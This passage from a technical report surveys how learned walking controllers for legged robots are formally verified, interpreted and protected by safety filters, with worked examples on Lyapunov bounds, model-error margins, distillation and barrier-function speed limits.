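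Their first system was a simple vehicle with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. They trained a linear controller and a small neural network to drive it past two obstacles. With the linear controller, every sampled path avoided the obstacles, but the computed sets overlapped one of them, so safety was not proved. With the neural network, the sets stayed clear of both obstacles for all 24 steps. In another test, the set at step 23 fitted inside the set at step 22. This proves that the vehicle never leaves the larger set once inside it, by the same reasoning as for the walker's tube.

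The largest system was a quadrotor model with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. The sets avoided two obstacles over 20 steps of 0.4 seconds. The network had 96 hidden neurons and roughly 2,600 parameters, while locomotion policies can have millions. The model has no contacts. The proof assumes the equations are exact and the quadrotor starts within a stated box.

For legged robots, the principle may prove more useful than the results so far. A developer who intends to verify a policy could favour one that a verifier can bound tightly, just as engineers design machines to be easy to inspect. It is not yet known whether a policy can be made easy to verify without losing its ability to recover from a stumble.

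#### Putting a Lyapunov function into the reward

A third approach is to prove something about the training problem before training a policy. It uses a control Lyapunov function, a function V such that at every state, at least one available action reduces V fast enough. The reward favours a low V and penalises actions that reduce it too slowly. Robots trained this way have walked outdoors.

Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the policy with the best possible score under such a reward is exponentially stable, at least near the goal. In their basic formulation, the expected future cost J obeys

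J(next state) ≤ (1 − λ) × J(current state)

where λ is the rate of decrease that the reward asks for. With λ = 0.1, the cost falls by at least 10 per cent at every step and is below a tenth of its original value after 22 steps. They prove a similar result for the form of reward that developers actually use, provided that extra terms such as penalties on effort are small enough compared with the Lyapunov term.

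Unlike the other proofs, the theorem has no limit on the number of state variables, but its assumptions are strong. It requires a known, valid control Lyapunov function for the robot and the existence of an optimal policy, which PPO is not guaranteed to find. Olkin and colleagues partly address this problem by proving that a policy whose actions stay within a fixed distance of the optimal ones still brings the system close to the goal, though perhaps not exactly to it. An assessor would need to know that distance to use this result, and nobody can measure it without the optimal policy.

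Olkin and colleagues compared the theory with numerical results for a mass that moves along a line and for a pole on a cart. A policy trained with PPO for the mass satisfied the predicted bound from all 2,000 sampled starting states. They also trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, which went from standing still to a steady walk, and its deviation from the gait shrank at successive landings. The walk is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover it. They leave foot impacts, convergence to a gait instead of a single point, and the limits of neural networks to future work.

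| Work | System | State variables | Foot impacts | Controller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Compass-gait walker | 4 | Yes | Best possible, or handwritten | Returns to the gait, apart from grid errors |
| Madabushi and colleagues | Flat walker with extending legs | 4 | Yes | Linear feedback | Stays in a tube around the gait |
| Long and colleagues | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | No | Network trained with its certificate | Returns to the goal |
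| Chaudhury and colleagues | Simplified quadrotor | 6 | No | Network trained for verification | Avoids obstacles for 20 steps |
| Olkin and colleagues | Any that meets the assumptions | Any | No | Optimal policy for the reward | Returns to the goal exponentially |

None of these results combines foot impacts with a proof about a trained network, and a learned walking controller needs both.

### When the model is wrong

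Even a complete proof for a 36-variable quadruped would apply only to a model of the robot. The proof would make assumptions about masses, motors and floors that might not hold for a real robot on a wet floor, so the robot could fall even though the proof was valid.

The usual reply is to prove more than the exact model needs. Return to the robot whose speed deviation shrinks by a factor of 0.6 at each step, and suppose this holds for deviations of up to 0.25 m/s. Now let the model be wrong by up to e at every step, in whichever direction does the most harm. A robot at the edge of the range has a deviation of at most

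0.6 × 0.25 + e = 0.15 + e

after the next step. As long as e is no more than 0.10 m/s, the robot stays within the range for ever. If e is only 0.02 m/s, the deviation eventually settles to at most 0.02 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.05 m/s. If e can reach 0.12 m/s, the proof fails, because errors of that size could push the deviation to 0.30 m/s.

The methods for larger systems can include such margins. Choi and colleagues repeated their computation for the compass-gait walker with an unknown torque at the hip, such as unmodeled friction, and assumed it took the worst value within a limit at every moment. The region shrank but was still larger than the handwritten controller's. Under a constant disturbance at the limit, the handwritten controller failed from a state only slightly off the gait, while the robust one recovered. Olkin and colleagues prove that their optimal policy keeps the system near the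 goal under any bounded disturbance, with a remaining deviation that depends on the disturbance's size.

Such a margin covers every sequence of errors within the limit, including the harmful ones that an adversary looks for. This coverage is the best argument for attempting proofs, even on simplified models, because adding random errors to a simulation cannot establish it.

The reply works only if the limit on the errors is true. That limit has to come from measurements on the robot, not from the proof, and measurements can establish it only with a stated probability. If the limit held on 97 per cent of steps, a robot taking two steps a second would violate the proof's assumptions about every 17 seconds. Many of those steps would do no harm, but the proof would not cover them. A larger margin makes such steps rarer but shrinks the proven region, possibly to nothing.

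A margin also cannot account for some kinds of error. If a foot gets stuck in a grating or misses the edge of a stair, different equations apply, and a limit on hip friction does not cover that change. An assessor should therefore check which errors the margin includes as well as how large it is. For example, a proof that allows for 20 per cent more joint friction may give little assurance on a site where the main danger is loose gravel.

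In July 2026, Frey and colleagues wrote that "a substantial gap remains" between practice and formal guarantees, and the proofs so far support that assessment. Some of the progress they cite is in navigation, which involves far fewer state variables than controlling the legs. There, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability has reduced safety violations by learned controllers on quadrupeds.

Defining which states are safe is especially hard when the robot cannot observe everything that matters. A Lyapunov function takes the robot's true state as its input, but a blind policy has only joint readings and an estimate of the trunk's tilt. These can be the same whether the next foothold is solid ground or a hole. The policy acts the same way in both cases, so a proof has to cover both, or the operational design domain has to exclude such holes.

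## Explaining what the network has learned

A tester can measure how often a policy fails without knowing why. An explanation would still be useful if it identified conditions in which failure is likely, because testers could try those first. But most published explanations of walking policies come from runs in which the robot walked normally, so an assessor has to check whether each one predicted a failure that someone then observed or only described normal walking.

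### Why small networks are hard to read

Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, list locomotion policies with between 80,000 and 4.2 million parameters. The smallest has 48 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and 12 outputs, which makes

(48 × 256 + 256) + (256 × 256 + 256) + (256 × 12 + 12) = 81,420

numbers. At 500 to a page, an engineer could print them on about 160 pages, and reading them would explain almost nothing.

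Single units in a network rarely have a meaning of their own. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for networks that control robot arms. A layer can represent more quantities than it has units, so each unit mixes parts of several quantities. If a unit's value rises both when the trunk leans and when a foot slips, the value alone does not reveal which happened.

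A gait depends on the joint controllers, the legs and the ground as well as the network's weights. *Quantifying Mechanical Intelligence in Legged Robots with Information Theory* (Patterson, 2026) even treats the body's dynamics as a computation. The same weights can produce a steady trot on one floor and a fall on another, so nobody can find the cause of the fall in the weights alone.

*SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a blind policy has to use its memory of earlier sensor readings to distinguish footholds that produce similar current readings. An inspector who sees only the current readings therefore cannot predict what the policy will do next.

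Finally, nobody has written down the intended gait, so there is nothing to compare the network with. Someone who worked out exactly how a policy times the robot's hind legs would still not know whether that timing was wrong.

Research on interpreting robots' networks started late. In 2025 *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* noted that there had been relatively little of it compared with research on networks for images and text.

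### Which sensors influence the actions

In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly each sensor reading affects a policy's output. They trained policies for a simulated Unitree A1 to trot, bound and get up after a fall. Each policy received 64 sensor values of nine types, including joint angles, joint torques, foot contacts and the direction of gravity.

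The obvious measure of influence is the gradient, the change in an output per small change in an input, but it can mislead. Suppose an action equals the input x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for anything larger. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that the input does not matter, yet the action would drop from 1 to 0 if x were 0. Yu and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one:

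influence = (x − baseline) × average gradient along the line

With a baseline of 0, the average gradient in the example is 0.5 and the influence is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the action. For the A1, they set every baseline to zero, evaluated 25 points on each line, and added up the sizes of the influences on all the joint targets. They then set below-average values to zero and summed the rest over the whole motion.

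Joint angles, the direction of gravity, and the trunk's linear and angular velocity accounted for about 80 per cent of the total. The direction of gravity mattered most while the robot was rolling over to get up, and the joint angles mattered most once it was standing.

To check the ranking, Yu and colleagues trained new policies on only the most important inputs for each skill. These policies scored 94 to 99 per cent as high as policies given all nine types of input. Policies trained on the five least important types reached only 12 per cent of the full policies' forward-speed score for trotting and 6 per cent for bounding. The comparison is imperfect because the policies with fewer inputs also started their training episodes from carefully chosen poses, while the full policies started from random ones. But starting poses alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap in forward speed.

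The ranking therefore predicted which policies would learn to walk well, which helps a designer choose sensors, but not when a finished policy would fall. A sensor that matters only in the fifth of a second after a stumble adds almost nothing to a sum over ordinary steps. Foot contact, for example, ranked low, and Yu and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the ground was simple, so an assessor should not conclude that a robot can do without contact sensing on stairs. The baseline is also questionable. The gravity reading always has length one, so a baseline of zero corresponds to no posture, and part of each average comes from inputs the robot can never receive.

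The trotting and bounding policies also received a clock signal that marked the phase of the gait. This signal accounted for 28 per cent of the influence in trotting and 38 per cent in bounding, more than any type of sensor reading. A policy that depends so much on a clock may keep stepping on schedule when a foot lands late. An assessor could test for this by lowering the ground under one foot.

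### What the memory does

Some policies contain a recurrent layer, which passes a set of numbers, its memory, from each control cycle to the next. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) examines two such policies for a simulated ANYmal, each with a memory of 256 numbers. The training algorithm traced the memory's effects back over 16 steps (320 milliseconds) for one policy and 4 steps (80 milliseconds) for the other.

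The robot was much harder to knock over with the policy trained on longer sequences. After training with random pushes, that policy reliably recovered from sideways forces of 3 to 3.5 times the robot's weight, depending on the direction, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for the other policy. The training pushes were far weaker, at most 0.23 times the robot's weight along each axis.

Rush and colleagues then looked for fixed points, memory states that would stay the same from one cycle to the next if the sensor inputs were zero. They computed eigenvalues around each one, as engineers do for a gait. A fixed point is an attractor if every small deviation from it dies out, and a saddle if deviations grow in at least one direction and shrink in others. The robust policy had three fixed points (two attractors and one saddle), while the fragile one had seven, including four saddles. When the sensor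 inputs were zero and the command was to stand still, the fragile policy stepped in place and the robust one stood without stepping.

This difference is weak evidence that saddles make a robot fall, because it comes from only two networks and the researchers already knew from the push tests which was the fragile one. They also trained a policy without memory, which has no fixed points of this kind. It recovered from pushes better than the fragile recurrent policy, and when the policies were trained without pushes, it was the best of the three. The number of fixed points therefore cannot be a general measure of robustness. To find out whether it predicts robustness among recurrent policies, someone would have to rank a dozen new ones by their number of fixed points before running the push tests.

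Rush and colleagues also disturbed the memory directly while the robot walked. Disturbing it in the direction it was already changing shifted the timing of the gait, and the memory returned to its usual cycle in less than half a stride. Disturbing it at right angles to that direction had almost no effect. *From Data-Fitting to Discovery* (Rush, Jayaram and Humbert, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, found that activity in recurrent layers follows smoother, less tangled paths than activity in the layers that produce the actions. Both findings concern how the legs keep their rhythm when nothing disturbs them.

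Researchers can answer more practical questions by intervening on the network, for example by erasing its memory. In *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a policy for a simulated Unitree G1 whose memory holds 3,609 numbers. The policy succeeded in 61 of 63 trials on slopes, stairs and rough ground. A trial counted as a success if the robot stayed up for 12 seconds and covered at least 70 per cent of the commanded distance. When they erased the memory before every control cycle in a subset of 21 trials, successes fell from 19 to none, and every run ended within 1.3 seconds.

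The controller also has a branch for a depth camera, but its actions did not change when Guan and colleagues replaced the depth input at 252 recorded moments with three artificial patterns. This causal result matters for testing because a policy that ignores its camera cannot prepare for a step before touching it. However, the controller had received a blank depth image throughout the trials, and none of the substitutes was a realistic picture. A real camera image might activate the branch, in which case connecting a camera would change the robot's behaviour in ways that no trial had covered.

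Pan and colleagues read a policy's memory without altering it, using linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's values, fitted to match a physical quantity such as the height of the ground. In their blind walking policy, probes could recover information about the terrain and the robot's body from every layer the researchers examined, up to the last one before the actions. This was partly expected, because training had rewarded the network for retaining those quantities. Probes also cannot establish that the policy uses this information. Testing that requires changing the information and seeing whether the actions change, as Guan and colleagues did with the camera input.

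### Copying the policy into a readable model

A different approach, called distillation, is to train a simpler model to imitate the network and then read the simpler model. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion* (Acero and Li, 2024) applies distillation to four policies for a simulated A1, one each for walking, trotting, pacing and bounding.

They made three kinds of copy:

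- Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.
- An additive model adds up one curve for each input, plus a table for some pairs of inputs. An engineer can plot every curve and see what it contributes to a joint target.
- Symbolic regression searches for a formula built from operations such as sines, squares, sums and products.

A copy trained only on the original's walking gets no data on the states that its own small errors lead to. Acero and Li therefore let the copy control the robot, with the original taking over at regular intervals, on every step at first and on every eighth by the end. For every state the robot visited, they recorded the action the original would have taken, and they trained the copy on those records. Each original had trained on 205 hours of simulated motion, while each copy needed only 10 minutes.

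The match on held-back data was measured with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the original's outputs. A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy that always outputs the original's average output scores 0.

| Copy | Walk | Trot | Pace | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Additive model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Formula | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

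When the copies controlled the robot on their own, the trees and additive models kept it walking for the full length of the trials. The formulas kept it going for no more than a couple of gait cycles, although each had up to 90 terms and was hard to read. The boosted trees for walking earned over 10 per cent more reward than the network they imitated, which means that they behave differently from it, since a perfect imitation would earn the same reward.

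In the copies, the most influential inputs for most joints were the targets from the previous cycle. This shows that each target resembles the last one, which is a modest finding because the same is true of almost any smooth gait. Acero and Li suggest more useful applications, such as calculating which sensor reading would push a joint target past a limit, or tracing the cause of one bad action after a malfunction. They demonstrated the second kind of explanation on an ordinary stride, and did not use either kind to predict a fall.

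*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) measured a copy's agreement with the original policy separately from its score on the task, using video games and a simple physics simulation instead of robots. Both measures are necessary, but even together they can make a copy look better than it is. One of the original game-playing policies took the same action throughout its recorded games, so a model that always outputs that action would agree with it perfectly without explaining anything about it.

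### Why a proof about the copy does not cover the original

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the original network computes. A copy of the network can produce nearly the same outputs without being a faithful explanation. Acero and Li copied the same policies with boosted trees and with additive models. Both kinds of copy matched the policies closely but ranked the inputs differently, so at most one of the two rankings can be right about the network.

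The disagreement can arise because many inputs rise and fall together in normal walking. The knee's measured angle usually follows its previous target closely, so one copy can rely on the angle and another on the target, and both can score 0.99. The copies differ only when the angle and target differ, as they do when a foot catches on a kerb and the knee lags behind. They may therefore disagree when the robot trips, which is when an assessor most needs to know what the policy will do.

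A high R² does not rule this out, because it is calculated from the average squared error. If a knee target has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, its variance is 100, and an R² of 0.99 allows an average squared error of 1. The copy could be wrong by 1 degree in every state, or perfect in 99 per cent of states and wrong by 10 degrees in the rest, since 0.01 × 10² = 1. In the second case, at 50 cycles a second, 10-degree errors would occur once every two seconds on average, probably concentrated in unusual states.

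An assessor can apply a proof about the copy to the original only with a limit d on the difference between their outputs that holds in every state the proof covers. The difference then counts as one more model error. In the earlier example of a speed deviation that shrinks by a factor of 0.6 at each step, the proof held for errors of up to 0.10 m/s per step. Suppose that proof is about a copy, and each degree of difference in the joint targets changes the speed by at most 0.05 m/s by the next step. The proof then also holds for the original if d is at most 2 degrees. A copy that differs from the original by 10 degrees in a few states fails this condition, even if its average error is small.

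Sampling cannot establish d for every state, but a network verifier could in principle bound the difference between the decision tree and the original network. The tree divides the inputs into boxes and gives a constant output in each, so the verifier would have to bound the network's output on each box and compare it with the tree's constant. With dozens of inputs, the boxes can be very wide, and the resulting bound may be too loose to use.

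Test results from the copy do not automatically apply to the original network either. If the copy completes 342 runs without a fall, that result applies only to the copy. The developer can install the copy on the robot in place of the network, so that every test and proof applies to the software that runs. Acero and Li's results suggest that this need not reduce performance in simulation, though they did not try it on hardware. Alternatively, a tester can use the copy only to look for failures and replay each one on the original. If the original also falls, the failure is real even if the copy is not faithful.

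### Gait phases and branches in toy bodies

The next results come from simple simulated bodies that researchers use as benchmarks. These bodies do not represent any real machine, so the results provide evidence about the method of analysis but little evidence about how robots behave.

Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, studied HalfCheetah, a flat running figure with a front leg, a hind leg and six motors. They asked whether a trained policy divides its stride into phases, as biomechanics researchers divide a human step. Their procedure has four steps:

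1. Record 5,000 states from the trained policy and place them on a two-dimensional map, with similar states close together.
2. Group the points into clusters, trying every number of clusters from 2 to 20.
3. For each number, calculate how uncertain the next cluster is when the current one is known, and keep the number with the lowest uncertainty.
4. Treat each cluster as a phase and fit a separate additive model to the policy's actions in it.

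The measure of uncertainty is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of moving to each possible next cluster. It is zero if the next cluster is always the same.

The method found ten phases. Nine of them each led to one particular phase more than 70 per cent of the time. Phase 5, in which the body rises into the air, led to phase 0 in 276 of 546 cases and to phase 6 in 244. Its entropy was 0.87, compared with 0.11 for phase 1. The body repeated its normal stride from phase 0, but from phase 6 it leaned further back, landed on its hind leg or on both legs, and hopped again before rejoining the cycle.

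The additive models suggest that the speed at which the body pitches separates the two branches, because it contributed much more to the actions before a move to phase 6. Yasui and colleagues interpret this as the policy switching according to the body's momentum, and note that an average over the whole run would have hidden it. Of the phase results, this comes closest to explaining an irregularity, because the detour appears when the body fails to return directly to its normal stride. But the team did not change the pitching speed to see whether the branch changed with it, so the rule remains a correlation. The models' R² also ranged from 0.61 to 0.90 and was lowest in phase 1, when the front leg lands. The explanation was therefore least accurate at a foot impact, where simulation and proof are also most difficult.

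The same procedure did not find consistent phases in two other benchmark bodies, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D. Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, give two reasons. Similar postures can lead to different movements, and the entropy is low whenever a cluster is followed mostly by itself, which favours a few large clusters. They therefore added each action, the next state and the next action to the data for clustering. They also scored each cluster by

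(share of steps that leave the cluster) × (probability of its most common successor)

On average this raised the score from 0.17 to 0.46 for Ant and from 0.78 to 0.85 for HalfCheetah, but only from 0.007 to 0.023 for Walker2D. Walker2D's low score may partly reflect how the score is calculated, because long phases lower it even when the gait is regular. If every phase lasts ten steps and the order never varies, a tenth of steps leave the cluster and the most common successor has a probability of a tenth, so a perfectly regular gait scores 0.01. Walker2D stayed longer in each phase than the other bodies. A clearer map of a stride describes successful running, and neither paper used one to predict a fall.

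### Sensitivity in swing and stance, with a test on Spot

Tommaselli and colleagues extended their analysis of walking networks to a physical robot. They studied the policy's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The policy has 48 inputs and 12 outputs, so the table has 576 entries.

The effective rank summarises the table by the number of independent ways in which the outputs respond. A standard calculation reduces the table to a list of strengths, called singular values. Dividing each by their total gives shares pᵢ, and

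effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Four equal shares give a rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2, because one kind of response dominates.

Tommaselli and colleagues compared ordinary networks with a design called SimBa, which rescales its inputs and layers and adds connections that skip layers. Over all states of a simulated Spot, the two had almost the same rank, 9.85 for the ordinary networks and 9.77 for SimBa. The team then separated states with at most one foot on the ground (swing) from states with at least three (stance). SimBa's rank was 1.36 higher in swing than in stance, while the gap for ordinary networks was 0.11. Every SimBa policy had a larger gap than every ordinary one.

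SimBa policies also moved more smoothly. The team measured jitter as the share of the joint motion's energy above 10 Hz, since such fast shaking doesn't help the robot walk and can make the motors vibrate. In simulation, SimBa policies had about half the jitter of ordinary networks. In tests of five policies of each kind on the physical Spot, SimBa policies again had less jitter, and they also followed speed commands more accurately.

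The hardware test is stronger evidence for using SimBa than for using rank to find bad policies. The policies on the real Spot came from a different training task from those in the swing and stance analysis, so nobody checked whether a policy's gap predicted its jitter on the robot. The two designs also differ in several ways, any of which could affect both rank and smoothness. In addition, the method averages the Jacobian over many states before computing the rank, so a joint's responses can cancel if they go in opposite directions in different states.

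A further experiment showed that the diagnostic could mislead. When Tommaselli and colleagues deliberately overtrained the policies by doubling the number of passes over each batch of data, the ordinary networks also developed a gap between swing and stance, but their gait reward did not improve. A developer who took the gap as a sign of health would have preferred the overtrained policies. They recommend treating a change in rank as a reason to inspect a policy more closely, not to choose it. Jitter is worth catching because it wears out hardware, but the researchers did not examine falls.

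### Controllers designed to be readable

A developer can restrict a network's structure so that each part has a known job, instead of explaining the network after training. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Growable and Interpretable Neural Control with Online Continual Learning*, did this for a physical six-legged robot with 18 motors. Their network, GOLLUM, has a column for each skill and a layer for each function. Within a column, four units are active in turn, two while a leg swings and two while it supports the body. A basic skill therefore consists of four sets of 18 motor positions, which an engineer can read and edit.

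GOLLUM also predicts the robot's sensor readings. If the actual readings differ from the prediction, the network adds a new column and learns a new skill in it, leaving the old skills intact. The robot learned to walk, climb slopes and bounce within an hour, without training in simulation.

The structure that makes the controller easy to interpret also limits what it can do. Sensor readings select the active column, but the positions within a column follow a fixed order. The ordinary policies described earlier can change every joint target on every cycle in response to a stumble. A six-legged robot can tolerate the restriction because it can keep several feet on the ground at once. A two-legged robot that trips needs a correction within a fraction of a second, which a fixed sequence would not provide. Nobody has run GOLLUM and a conventional learned policy on the same robot and course, so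 the size of the performance loss is unknown.

*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) uses a milder restriction for simulated characters. At each moment, a linear policy multiplies the state by a table of numbers that changes over time. That table is the policy's Jacobian, so an engineer can look up how strongly any joint responds to any reading. Training also penalises large entries in the Jacobian, which makes the motion less jittery. With an ordinary network, the penalty made each round of PPO about 1.5 times slower. A linear policy with 48 inputs and 12 outputs would still give the engineer 576 numbers to read at every moment of the gait.

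Handwritten controllers remain the most readable, but they followed speed commands less accurately than the learned policy in Hwangbo and colleagues' comparison on ANYmal. Acero and Li's trees and additive models performed as well as the original policies in simulation, so a more readable controller does not always perform worse. Their readability is still limited, because an engineer can follow any single tree or curve, but the robot's behaviour depends on the sum of all of them and on the ground.

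### Explanations that do detect failures, in robot arms

Ahmed and colleagues have come closer to what a verifier needs, but their work is on robot arms. They studied vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

One method trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the policy's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then matches features with concepts from a fixed list, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close". A feature keeps its name only if the match also holds on recordings that were not used to choose the name. For concepts that refer to an action, the researchers also tested whether the policy uses the matching feature, by forcing the feature to a high value while the robot was running. In one policy, this raised the share of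 movements in the named direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent for 12 of 14 concepts.

An alarm then compares the features in a new attempt with those in earlier successes and failures. If "about to close" is active while "near the bowl" is not, the system reports that the policy is about to close the gripper too early. Someone watching the arm could not distinguish this from an error in locating the bowl. For one policy, the alarm scored a failing attempt higher than a successful one about 99 per cent of the time. An alarm based on the raw activity separated the two almost as well, but it gave twice as many false alarms and could not give reasons for its alarms.

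Ahmed and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a physical arm. None of the studies of walking networks above includes a comparable test of whether an explanation can separate failing runs from successful ones in data not used to develop it. Walking has one advantage for such a test, because adversaries in simulation can produce thousands of falls. Researchers could name features using falls produced by one adversary, then check whether those features still identify the cause of falls produced by another. They would also have to measure how early the warning comes. Guan and colleagues' humanoid fell within 1.3 seconds of losing its memory, which leaves far less time to react than an arm has when reaching for a bowl.

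## Protecting people and the robot when the controller fails

A warning that a robot is about to fall helps only if something can act on it in time. A learned policy may still fail in service despite tests, proofs and explanations, so developers add protective software and hardware. The most familiar protection for a walking robot is a button that cuts the power, but pressing it can cause an accident.

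### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

Most factory machines stop moving and become much safer when they lose power. But a standing humanoid collapses, because its joints go limp and its motors can no longer correct its balance.

The Unitree G1 stands 1.3 m tall and weighs 35 kg, according to Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*. If it fell like a stiff, uniform pole, its head would reach the floor at

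√(3 × 9.81 × 1.3) ≈ 6.2 m/s

A limp robot folds at the knees and hips, so its fall is harder to predict. Anyone within about 1.3 m could be hit, including a person who reaches for a stop button on the robot. Four-legged robots are lower and more likely to sink onto their bellies, but on stairs they can still slide or roll onto someone below.

A legged robot can lose power briefly without falling. When Xu and colleagues switched off a G1's motor torque for half a second, their policy regained balance once the torque returned. A policy cannot recover this way after someone presses a stop button, because the torque stays off.

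A better response to a nearby person may be to lower the robot while its motors still work. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes Digit 5, which Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026. The robot watches for people and avoids them, stops or sits down, depending on what it detects. Cutting the power can do much less harm once the robot is seated. But sitting down takes time and requires working motors and a working controller. If a knee motor fails in mid-stride, people may be protected only if they are too far away for the robot to fall on them.

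Developers can combine several layers of protection, each of which acts at a different stage of a failure.

| Layer | When it acts | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed filter | The robot approaches a person too fast | Lowers the commanded speed | The person's position and enough braking |
| Foothold filter | A simulation of the next steps predicts a collision | Chooses other footholds | Obstacle positions and computing time |
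| Recovery controller | The trunk leaves its normal range of motion | Takes over until the robot is steady | A state from which recovery is possible |
| Protective fall | A fall has become unavoidable | Directs or softens the landing | A reliable warning before impact |
| Fence or exclusion zone | A person could come within reach | Keeps people out or stops the routine | A site where people can stay away |

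These layers can make a partly verified policy acceptable because the safety claim no longer depends on the network alone. If a filter limits the robot's speed near people, an assessor can check the filter, which may be a few lines of arithmetic, instead of proving that a network with 80,000 parameters will always slow down. The assessor must still check that the legs can carry out the filtered command.

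### A speed limit that depends on distance

A safety filter changes a command or action when it predicts a violation. Many filters use a barrier function h, a function of the robot's state that is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative in unsafe states. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. As the robot nears the limit, h becomes small and may decrease only slowly. At the limit it may not decrease at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys this rule therefore stays safe. For h to qualify as a barrier function, the robot must have at least one command that satisfies the rule in every safe state.

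Suppose a robot must stay at least D = 1 m from a person. If d is the current distance, the barrier function is h = d − D. When the robot approaches a stationary person at speed v, h falls at the rate v, so the rule becomes

v ≤ α × (d − D)

With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach a person at up to 1.5 m/s from 4 m away, 1.0 m/s from 3 m and 0.5 m/s from 2 m. At 1 m it must stop. If the operator commands 1.2 m/s, the filter changes nothing until the person is 3.4 m away, then slows the robot gradually.

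If the person walks towards the robot at speed w, the limit drops to α × (d − D) − w. With w = 1 m/s, the robot must have stopped by the time they are 3 m apart. At 2 m the limit is −0.5 m/s, so the robot must back away, which a wall behind it may prevent.

The calculation also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. To follow the limit exactly, the robot has to slow down at a rate of α × v. At 1.5 m/s, this is 0.75 m/s² with α = 0.5 and 4.5 m/s² with α = 3. The legs may not be able to brake as hard as 4.5 m/s² without tipping the robot over.

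Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *FAITH* how badly a filter can fail when it doesn't account for limits on acceleration and braking. They simulated a point that had to stay within one unit of the centre and could accelerate or brake by at most one unit. They trained policies with a barrier filter that assumed instant changes of speed. With α = 0.5, 99.95 per cent of runs stayed in bounds, but none did with α = 3. The filter was valid for its simplified model in both cases, so an assessor has to compare the braking it assumes with what the real robot can do on the slipperiest floor in its domain.

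### Filtering in service or in training

If a filter is used only after deployment, the policy may constantly output commands that the filter has to change. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) also uses the filter during training, so the policy learns to output safe commands itself.

Their filter changes the policy's request as little as possible. Suppose the policy requests 1.0 m/s towards an obstacle and 0.5 m/s sideways, and the barrier function permits an approach at 0.6 m/s. The filter reduces the approach to 0.6 m/s and leaves the sideways speed alone. A short formula gives the corrected request, so thousands of simulated robots can use the filter at every step. The reward also penalises the policy whenever the filter has to correct its request.

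Yang, Werner and colleagues tested the parts of this method on the simple task of steering a point around obstacles to a goal, in 1,000 random layouts.

| What training included | Success with a filter in service | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, the policy trained with a filter but no penalty did worse than the policy trained without a filter. The filter had corrected every dangerous command during training, so training did little to reduce how often the policy issued them. An assessor should therefore ask what happens if the filter crashes or someone switches it off.

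The developers favour running without a filter, because noisy estimates of the robot's position make an explicit filter hard to use on hardware. Their G1 steered around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed 30 cm high steps on which an ordinary policy stumbled. But without the filter running, avoidance depends on what the policy has learned, and nothing enforces it. In the navigation test, removing the filter raised failures from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent, even for the policy trained with both parts. Where the sensors are good enough, it makes sense to train with the filter and keep it running afterwards. The filter can then stay in place when the developer retrains the policy.

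### Searching for safer footholds

A barrier function based on distance treats the robot as a single moving shape, so it cannot stop a foot from landing on a cable. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, instead filter the footholds. Their walking policy takes desired foot positions as input and turns them into joint targets 50 times a second. The filter leaves the policy unchanged and updates its footholds about three times a second:

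1. Predict: simulate the next five footsteps with the policy and a full physics model, and check whether any part of the robot would hit an obstacle.
2. Intervene only if needed: if the simulation shows no collision, send the planned foothold to the policy unchanged.
3. Search: otherwise, create 512 random variations of the plan, move any foothold that lies on an obstacle to free ground, and simulate every variation. Combine them into a better plan and repeat this three times.
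4. Execute: send the first foothold of the new plan to the policy, then start again from the robot's new state.

Each variation gets a score S for good walking, with a large deduction for collisions and a learned estimate of the reward after the fifth step. In the combined plan it has the weight

exp( λ × (S − best score) )

With λ = 1, a plan that scores one point below the best gets 37 per cent of the best plan's weight in the average, and one that scores five points below gets less than 1 per cent. If one good plan steps to the left of a box and another to the right, their average can put the foot on the box, so the filter again moves footholds to free ground, this time in the final plan.

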